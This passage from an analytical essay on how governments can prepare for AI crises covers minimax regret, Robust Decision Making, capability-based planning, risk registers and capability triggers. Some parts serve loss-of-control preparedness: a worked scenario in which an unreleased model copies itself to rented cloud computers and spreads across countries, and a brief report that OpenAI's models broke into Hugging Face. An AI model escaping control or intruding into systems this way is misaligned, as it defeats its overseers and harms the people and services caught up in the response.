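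These cases show that governments and researchers can use the methods on real problems, but don't yet provide strong evidence that the methods improve decisions. It will be decades before anyone can judge a flood plan for 2100. Flood planners also have an advantage over AI planners, because anyone can measure the sea level and nobody can keep it secret.

Researchers have completed very few computational applications to AI. The closest is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses minimax regret to choose how much of the most advanced computing power to commit to safety before anyone knows how the technology will behave. The paper considers thirteen versions of the technology: a baseline, nine that each change one feature, and three that combine adverse changes. A rule's regret is how many percentage points higher the probability of catastrophe is than under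 the best rule someone could have chosen if they had known the true version.

This is a real calculation about takeoff, but its thirteen chosen cases can't reveal failures the way thousands of varied ones can. Its most important numbers are also inputs to the calculation. In the reference case, AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and a twelve-month pause at the start reduces this to 40 percent. Someone who thinks the risk at full speed is 5 percent would learn little from the results, but could run the same procedure with their own numbers.

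A project proposed in 2026 would come closer to full Robust Decision Making. It would build a model of AI governance with the EMA Workbench, open-source software for running a model under many assumptions and analysing the results. The model would generate tens of thousands of futures, including events such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and think tanks would test their strategies and policy proposals against them. The proposal's author knew of nobody already doing this for AI governance.

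The author also identifies some weaknesses in the proposal, but considers the benefits greater. Companies and governments have reasons to keep their progress secret, so a signpost may become visible only when it is already time to act. Think tanks that rely on the same model may also make the same mistakes, whereas today their mistakes differ, which gives some protection. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principles using researchers' ratings instead of simulations.

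### The case for using probabilities anyway

Regret ignores probabilities, which is wasteful if people know something about them. Suppose everyone agrees that the medium future has a 30 percent chance, and let p be the probability of the fast one. The slow future then has a probability of 0.7 − p, and the expected losses are:

- wait: 12 + 100p
- build now: 30
- build in stages: 13 + 40p

Building in stages has the lowest expected loss if p is between about 2 and 42 percent, so people who disagree about p within that range can still agree on what to do. Above that range, a government that followed minimax regret would choose the wrong plan. Building in stages is also a good compromise between an adviser who puts p at 1 percent and one who puts it at 10 percent. The first would prefer to wait, but expects to lose only 0.4 more by building in stages, while the second expects to lose 5 by waiting.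 If the trigger fires late, the range shrinks to between 5 and about 21 percent, which leaves less room for disagreement about p.

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that experts disagree so much about when transformative AI will arrive that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates instead of joining a "short timelines" or "long timelines" camp. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years.

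Even forecasters known for early dates spread their probability over many years. Ord calculates that one of Kokotajlo's forecasts implies a 28 percent chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65 percent of the probability. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, but that doesn't change the point about planning.

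Ord warns officials against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date suits them because experts can't rule it out. Ord compares such officials to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which will probably happen only when the events have begun and few good options remain. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that the median was still 2038, but that arrival within nine months couldn't be ruled out.

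Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. But people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on it and neglecting projects that take longer. A book, for example, needs about five years to have much effect. If transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving before then, the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. A five-year project that would do three times as much good as the best quick one is the better choice unless the chance that it finishes too late exceeds two-thirds. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November 2026 dates might well put the chance that high, but Ord would not.

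The same effort may do more good in some futures than in others, so this difference matters as well as each future's probability. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* calls it leverage. If AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early, work that helps only if it does must be more than four times as effective as work that helps only if AI arrives later (0.8/0.2 = 4) to do more expected good. Work aimed at early arrival may be that effective because so few people would have time to contribute, but later arrival would give research fields and organisations more time to grow.

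Ord's approach doesn't remove deep uncertainty, because even a broad distribution is one person's, and a minister with a different one has no obvious reason to accept it. The approach works best when planners use it as Lempert and colleagues used their 51 bad futures, to see how far the probabilities would have to move to change the decision.

### Probabilities hidden in the range

Critics can reply that Robust Decision Making doesn't avoid probabilities, because someone has to choose which futures to include. In the warning-time example, waiting failed in half of the runs. If the analyst had let T go up to 120 months instead of 60, it would have failed in a quarter of them. Both figures depend on the chosen range, so neither is the probability that waiting will fail. The box that PRIM found, T below 30, is less arbitrary because its density and coverage are the same in both cases.

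Minimax regret is even more sensitive to the choice of futures, because leaving one out is the same as giving it a probability of zero. In the example with three plans, suppose officials read METR's report on Anthropic and decide that slow progress is no longer plausible. Without the slow future, the maximum regret is 70 for waiting, 20 for building in stages and 10 for building now. The choice changes to building now because of a judgement about probability that the calculation doesn't show.

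Lempert and colleagues made such judgements too. They sampled 5,000 futures for their main test but discarded more than half because the population in 2050 looked implausible. They also treated the remaining futures within each group as equally likely when calculating how probable the 51 bad ones would have to be. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures at first and remove them later if they affect the result and still seem implausible. This lets other people see the judgement and challenge it.

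Analysts can also assign probabilities to some uncertainties and not others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain numbers within each climate model but gives no probabilities to the competing model structures. It then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the structures, and this policy cuts emissions faster. For AI, an analyst could average over the parameters within each of several takeoff models, then compare the response team's plans across the models. The comparison would be of little use if the same few people had built all the models.

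## Deciding what governments should prepare

Robust Decision Making compares finished plans, such as building the response team now or in stages. Before that, a government has to decide what a plan should contain. It could hire engineers, seek the legal power to shut down a data centre, stockpile vaccines or set up an emergency line to Beijing, but it can't afford everything. Capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, is one way to choose. Planners list response capabilities (things a government can do in a crisis) and ask how many different crises each would help with. They can do this without agreeing on which crisis is most likely.

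Mengesha and colleagues applied this method to AI in August 2026. They collected varied scenarios, rated response capabilities in each, and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules.

### Choosing the scenarios

The scenarios fall into four threat classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each class has three axes with two options each. For loss of control, the axes are whether few or many actors have the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already improved itself. For cyberattacks, they are whether someone intends the outcome, whether few or many actors have access, and whether a person approves the decisive action. This gives 8 scenarios per class and 32 in total, although the paper gives the total as 28 in some places and 29 in another. Where several scenarios fitted the same combination, the researchers chose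 the most severe one.

Fixing the axes in advance makes bias easier to see. The US government once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list was also weighted toward terrorism. The AI set is biased too, because every scenario in it is a crisis and most fit the UK government's *Take-Off* world better than its *Slow Burn* world. A capability that scores well would be useful in many kinds of emergency, but the score is not evidence that an emergency is coming.

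### Rating one capability in one scenario

Each of the 65 response capabilities on the list combines a function with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". To show how raters might judge the capability to contain computing power, we add our own dates and ratings to a scenario the researchers sketch, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented cloud computers. The model escapes on day 0, and its developer notices and tells the government on day 2. On day 9 the copies start renting machines from other cloud companies, and by day 30 they are running in a dozen countries.

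Raters first look for the earliest moment when the government could use the capability. By then, the scenario must have created a need for it, a well-meaning government must know about that need and agree to act, and the action must be able to reach its target. The government knows nothing on day 0, but all three conditions hold on day 2, so raters judge the effects of cutting off the machines then.

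| Criterion | What raters ask | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | Does the scenario create a need for it? | 1 (yes) | The copies need computers to run |
| Effectiveness (E) | Does it change the outcome? (1 = negligibly, 3 = it alters the course of the crisis) | 2 | It stops the known copies, but others may exist |
| Necessary (N) | Would the response fail without it? | 1 (yes) | Nothing else stops the machines |
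| Externalities (X) | What harm does the action itself do? (1 = only money and effort, 3 = severe harm) | 2 | Hospitals and firms on the same machines lose service for days |
| Deployable (D) | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | 0 (no) | Officials have no legal orders or contacts ready |

For the last criterion, raters look at the latest moment before delay makes the action weaker or more harmful, which here is day 8. We also rate the scenario's severity, S, as 2 on a scale from 1 (a national crisis) to 3 (an existential crisis).

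The "no-regret" rule turns such ratings into a score for each capability c:

No-regret(c) = |{s : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of", and s stands for a scenario. The score is the number of scenarios in which the capability applies, is at least partly effective, and has no severe side effects. Our example meets all three conditions, so it adds one to the score.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a no-regret capability as one that is useful in any future and never backfires, but the formula doesn't lower a capability's score for scenarios in which it backfires. A capability that helps in 20 scenarios and does severe harm in 8 would outrank one that helps in 15 and never does harm. The formula also leaves out the cost of building the capability and the rating for D. It has little to do with regret in the earlier sense, because it doesn't compare the result with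 the best available plan.

### Five rules and one pilot

A government with different priorities can apply another rule to the same ratings.

| Rule | A scenario counts if | Does our example count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | A = 1, E ≥ 2, X ≤ 2 | Yes |
| Decisive-only | E = 3, X ≤ 2 | No, it is only partly effective |
| Do-no-harm | E ≥ 2, X = 1 | No, hospitals lose service |
| Load-bearing | N = 1, E ≥ 2 | Yes |
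| Worst-case | N = 1, E ≥ 2, S = 3 | No, the crisis isn't existential |

In the pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Two forms of coordination, mobilising a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. If a larger study confirmed this result, a government could start on both before its ministers had agreed how much risk to accept.

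The decisive-only rule was the exception. Mobilising institutions satisfied it in one of the 28 scenarios (4 percent), while containing AI systems already in use satisfied it in nine (32 percent). Coordination seems to help in most crises but rarely to decide the outcome.

The rules agree partly because their definitions overlap. Any scenario that counts under decisive-only or do-no-harm also counts under no-regret, and any that counts under worst-case also counts under load-bearing. A capability that helps in almost every scenario will therefore tend to rank high whichever rule a government picks.

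Up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were rated indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, but none were in a power-concentration scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". If a government had all 12 and each worked with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would be 0.9¹², or 28 percent. If the loss-of-control finding is right, building half of the list may provide very little protection. But raters also mark a capability as necessary when other measures depend on it, so when a response is a long series of dependent steps, every capability in it is rated indispensable.

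A sample of 13 capabilities out of 65 is too small to identify the best ones. If the researchers had drawn the 13 at random, they would have had a 20 percent chance of including the most useful capability and less than a 1 percent chance of including all of the top three. The team that built the scenarios also did the rating, and two ratings are too few to measure how closely raters agree. A complete assessment would take one person up to 9,100 judgements (65 × 28 × 5). The team tried language models as raters, but would need to check them against experts before relying on them. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative. The pilot is evidence that a small team can carry out the method, but it provides hardly any evidence about what governments should buy.

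Their advice on coordination is still good, because it costs little and other evidence supports it. They recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts already exist with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. They cite a Chatham House study that found governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand. Players in RAND's *Robot Insurgency* games repeatedly faced the same need.

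### Ranking by likelihood and impact

Most governments start from a risk register, a list of threats ranked by likelihood and harm. Suppose a flood has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year, while an AI emergency would cost $20 billion. An adviser who puts the yearly probability of the AI emergency at 0.1 percent expects a loss of $20 million a year and ranks it far below the flood. Another who puts it at 2 percent expects a loss of $400 million a year and ranks it far above. The register works well for floods because past records narrow disagreement about their probability, but it works badly for AI emergencies, which lack such records.

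The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) assesses risks by likelihood and impact. According to the Cabinet Office's July progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), officials judge whether each risk could occur within two to five years and write one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. AI mostly appears outside the register. Ministers treat it as a chronic risk, and the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such medium- and long-term risks separately from the register's sudden emergencies. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) adds that officials monitor how AI affects the listed emergencies, for instance by making cyberattacks faster. Jarvis (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the science department keeps a separate AI register that includes loss-of-control scenarios.

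Mengesha and colleagues partly blame a rule that excludes risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The rule would not exclude AI if officials believed the experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, those experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That is about 2 percent a year, some 2,000 times the cutoff. The decision to class AI as a chronic risk probably matters more than the cutoff.

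### The influenza plan

Britain's preparation for a pandemic shows how a correct ranking can still lead to a bad plan. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) lists worst-case scenarios from three successive risk assessments and exercises held between 2003 and 2018. But the pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus that people could spread without symptoms, which the plans had not anticipated. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* quotes the inquiry's verdict that "too much reliance was placed on a single scenario". NHS Providers' summary of the findings (2024) also mentions an outdated pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011.

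A planner who had varied one assumption, whether people are infectious before they feel ill, would have seen the need to test and isolate people who seemed healthy. That assumption is easy to pick in hindsight, but a planner who could vary only three assumptions could have chosen others and missed it. The case therefore supports using several scenarios more strongly than it supports any particular way of choosing them.

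The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, according to the law firm Harper Macleod's summary. The Cabinet Office says its pandemic planning now includes all five routes of transmission, and it is reviewing whether to use multiple scenarios for other risks. Changes from that review will begin in 2027, at least two and a half years after the inquiry reported. If a government took that long to revise its AI scenarios, it would be using scenarios written before AI agents could do a day's work.

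### The National Capabilities Assessment

In the National Capabilities Assessment, which isn't specific to AI, UK officials already test how ready the government is for the worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. The 2026 round covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the results. The Cabinet Office says it is acting on the findings but treats the assessment as internal, so outsiders can't see which capabilities fell short.

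Mengesha and colleagues propose adding AI scenarios to this process instead of creating a new one. In August they considered it the only route open in the UK for preparing for a sudden AI crisis. Another opened in October, when a minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), announced work on a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle. The plans were still in development. Even a finished plan would need an assessment like the existing one, to check that the necessary engineers, legal powers and telephone numbers exist.

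The method also doesn't cover when a government should invest in each capability. Mengesha and colleagues leave this out deliberately, and triggers are used to decide it.

### RAND's triggers and companies' commitments

Sarma and colleagues want governments to review their existing plans when either of two triggers occurs: AI completes multiweek software projects, or it does more than half of AI research. They argue that "trip wires" that set off an automatic response work badly because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to challenge it for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

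That history can also support the opposite conclusion. If officials responded to each milestone with more discussion, a trigger that only starts a discussion may change nothing either. A sensible compromise is to make small, reversible steps automatic, such as hiring the response team's first engineers, and leave expensive or coercive steps to ministers.

AI companies have adopted if-then commitments, which are stricter on paper. A company promises to take specified precautions if its AI reaches a certain dangerous ability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that companies set different thresholds and that outsiders can't reliably confirm when a company has crossed one. Competition also weakens the promises. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals, and if every company added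 that condition, each could wait for the others to act first.

A company's commitment also covers only what that company will do. Reporting laws leave a similar gap on the government's side. According to Mengesha and colleagues, requirements to report serious AI incidents took effect in California in January 2026 and in the European Union in August, and New York's will follow in January 2027. All of them rely on someone in government being able to work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage.

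### Who measures the trigger?

RAND's software trigger may be close. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, models would complete two-week tasks in March 2027 and four-week tasks in late June. If the government started a response team at either point, the team would be ready between September and December 2028. That is just before AI does 90 percent of AI research in the worked example based on Kwa's model, and well after the AI Futures Project's current median of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

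The measurement is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12.5 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, officials could misjudge AI progress by about 13 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

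The choice of test also matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. A minister could cite that result to justify waiting, or the working-week result to justify acting. Officials should therefore specify the test, the success rate and who will run it before they know the score.

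Independent testers still depend on AI companies for information and access to models. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR was not paid, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. But Narayan described weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models, which suggests that the institute could lose it.

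### Who can act, and how quickly?

In the scenario where a model escapes to rented computers, someone must have the authority to order cloud companies to switch machines off. The October statement names three bodies helping to develop the UK's response and a separate taskforce that reports to the prime minister, but it doesn't specify which of them would be in charge during an incident. A UK parliamentary committee found a "distinct lack of clarity" about which departments are responsible for which parts of national security. The UK usually gives each risk a lead department, and officials could do the same for AI incidents within weeks.

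Measuring and deciding add to the time it takes to build the team. METR made its observations on 23 September and published them on 9 November, about a month and a half later. If ministers then take three months to decide and the team takes 18 months to build, the total is about 22.5 months. In the worked example, AI takes about 30 months to go from doing half of AI research to doing 90 percent, so the team is ready in time. At the fast end of Kwa's range, AI takes 15 months, and the team is more than seven months late. Private reporting to the government and a decision made in advance would save up to 4.5 months, but the team would still be at least three months late unless the government started building it earlier.

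For some emergencies, no trigger is early enough. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A response team is useful in the first kind, but the second requires governments to have already invested in limiting what an AI could attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a warning method from intelligence agencies, listing behaviours that could precede loss of control and tracking which of them people have observed. Officials would still have to decide how many of these signs are enough to act on.

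### The costs of being early or late

The usual argument for preparing early is that acting too late would be far worse than acting too soon. Sarma and colleagues take this seriously because, if transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvised. But they add that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution, since someone can always argue that it reduces some catastrophic risk. Early action also has drawbacks that are harder to see. Premature rules can favour large companies over new ones, obstruct people who publish their models openly and block AI tools for defence. They can also keep people from attempting inventions, and nobody can count how many are lost this way.

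Whether early preparation is worthwhile depends on the measure. Suppose the response team, once built, costs $20 million a year to keep and would still prevent $2 billion of damage in an emergency. Having it ready a year earlier is worthwhile if the chance of an emergency in that year is above 1 percent. Now suppose a licensing rule prevents the same damage but delays useful products worth $5 billion a year. Even a certain emergency would not justify that rule on these grounds alone, because the delay costs more than the damage prevented. People who call for "early preparation" often mean both kinds of measure, but the argument is much stronger for the response team.

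Preparations also go out of date. The US planning scenarios date from the mid-2000s and kept shaping the national capability list long after the threats had changed. A response team trained on the AI of 2027 could be just as outdated by 2031, so the yearly cost has to include retraining and new exercises.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that are useful whenever transformative AI arrives, such as building technical expertise in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds better protection for model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if transformative AI arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Governments that wait still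 need to prepare, because passing laws and setting up systems for higher unemployment benefits takes years.

### Have scenarios changed any decisions?

The clearest documented cases come from outside AI, and two of them went badly. The US capability list came directly from its 15 scenarios, so it focused too heavily on terrorism, as they did. The influenza scenario shaped Britain's pandemic plans for years. Scenarios can clearly influence governments, but that influence isn't evidence that the scenarios were good.

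Britain's *Exercise PEGASUS*, the country's largest pandemic exercise, is a more encouraging example. The Cabinet Office says that the exercise's initial findings informed the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026. Its statement doesn't identify which parts of the strategy would have been different without the exercise, and the full report is not due until this winter.

The National Audit Office records that the UK has invested in forecasting severe space weather since adding it to the risk register in 2011. Listing the risk may have led to the spending, or scientists' growing concern may have led to both. Either way, this is a reason to care whether the register includes AI emergencies.

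The public evidence on AI scenarios is mostly about the attention they received and how people intend to use them. *AI 2027* reached a large audience that included senior politicians. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) describes how the Government Office for Science wants departments to test their policies against its five scenarios, which is an aim rather than a result. The best-documented change of plan is at the AI Futures Project, which revised its own policy priorities as a result of writing a scenario. No government or AI company appears to have publicly credited a particular scenario or game with a new AI law, budget or policy.

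The October statement is the closest candidate because it promises something very like the response team. It came about four months after the UK published its AI scenarios, but it mentions neither the scenarios nor any game. It also came three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that break-in is at least as likely to have influenced ministers as any scenario or game.

Some influence may not be visible to outsiders. Officials who play RAND's games could return to their departments and fix a contact list without publicizing it, and the results of the National Capabilities Assessment are internal. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless believe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. A department could find out whether its exercises influence decisions more than forecasts have by recording its plan and budget before each exercise, then checking a year later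 what it changed and why.
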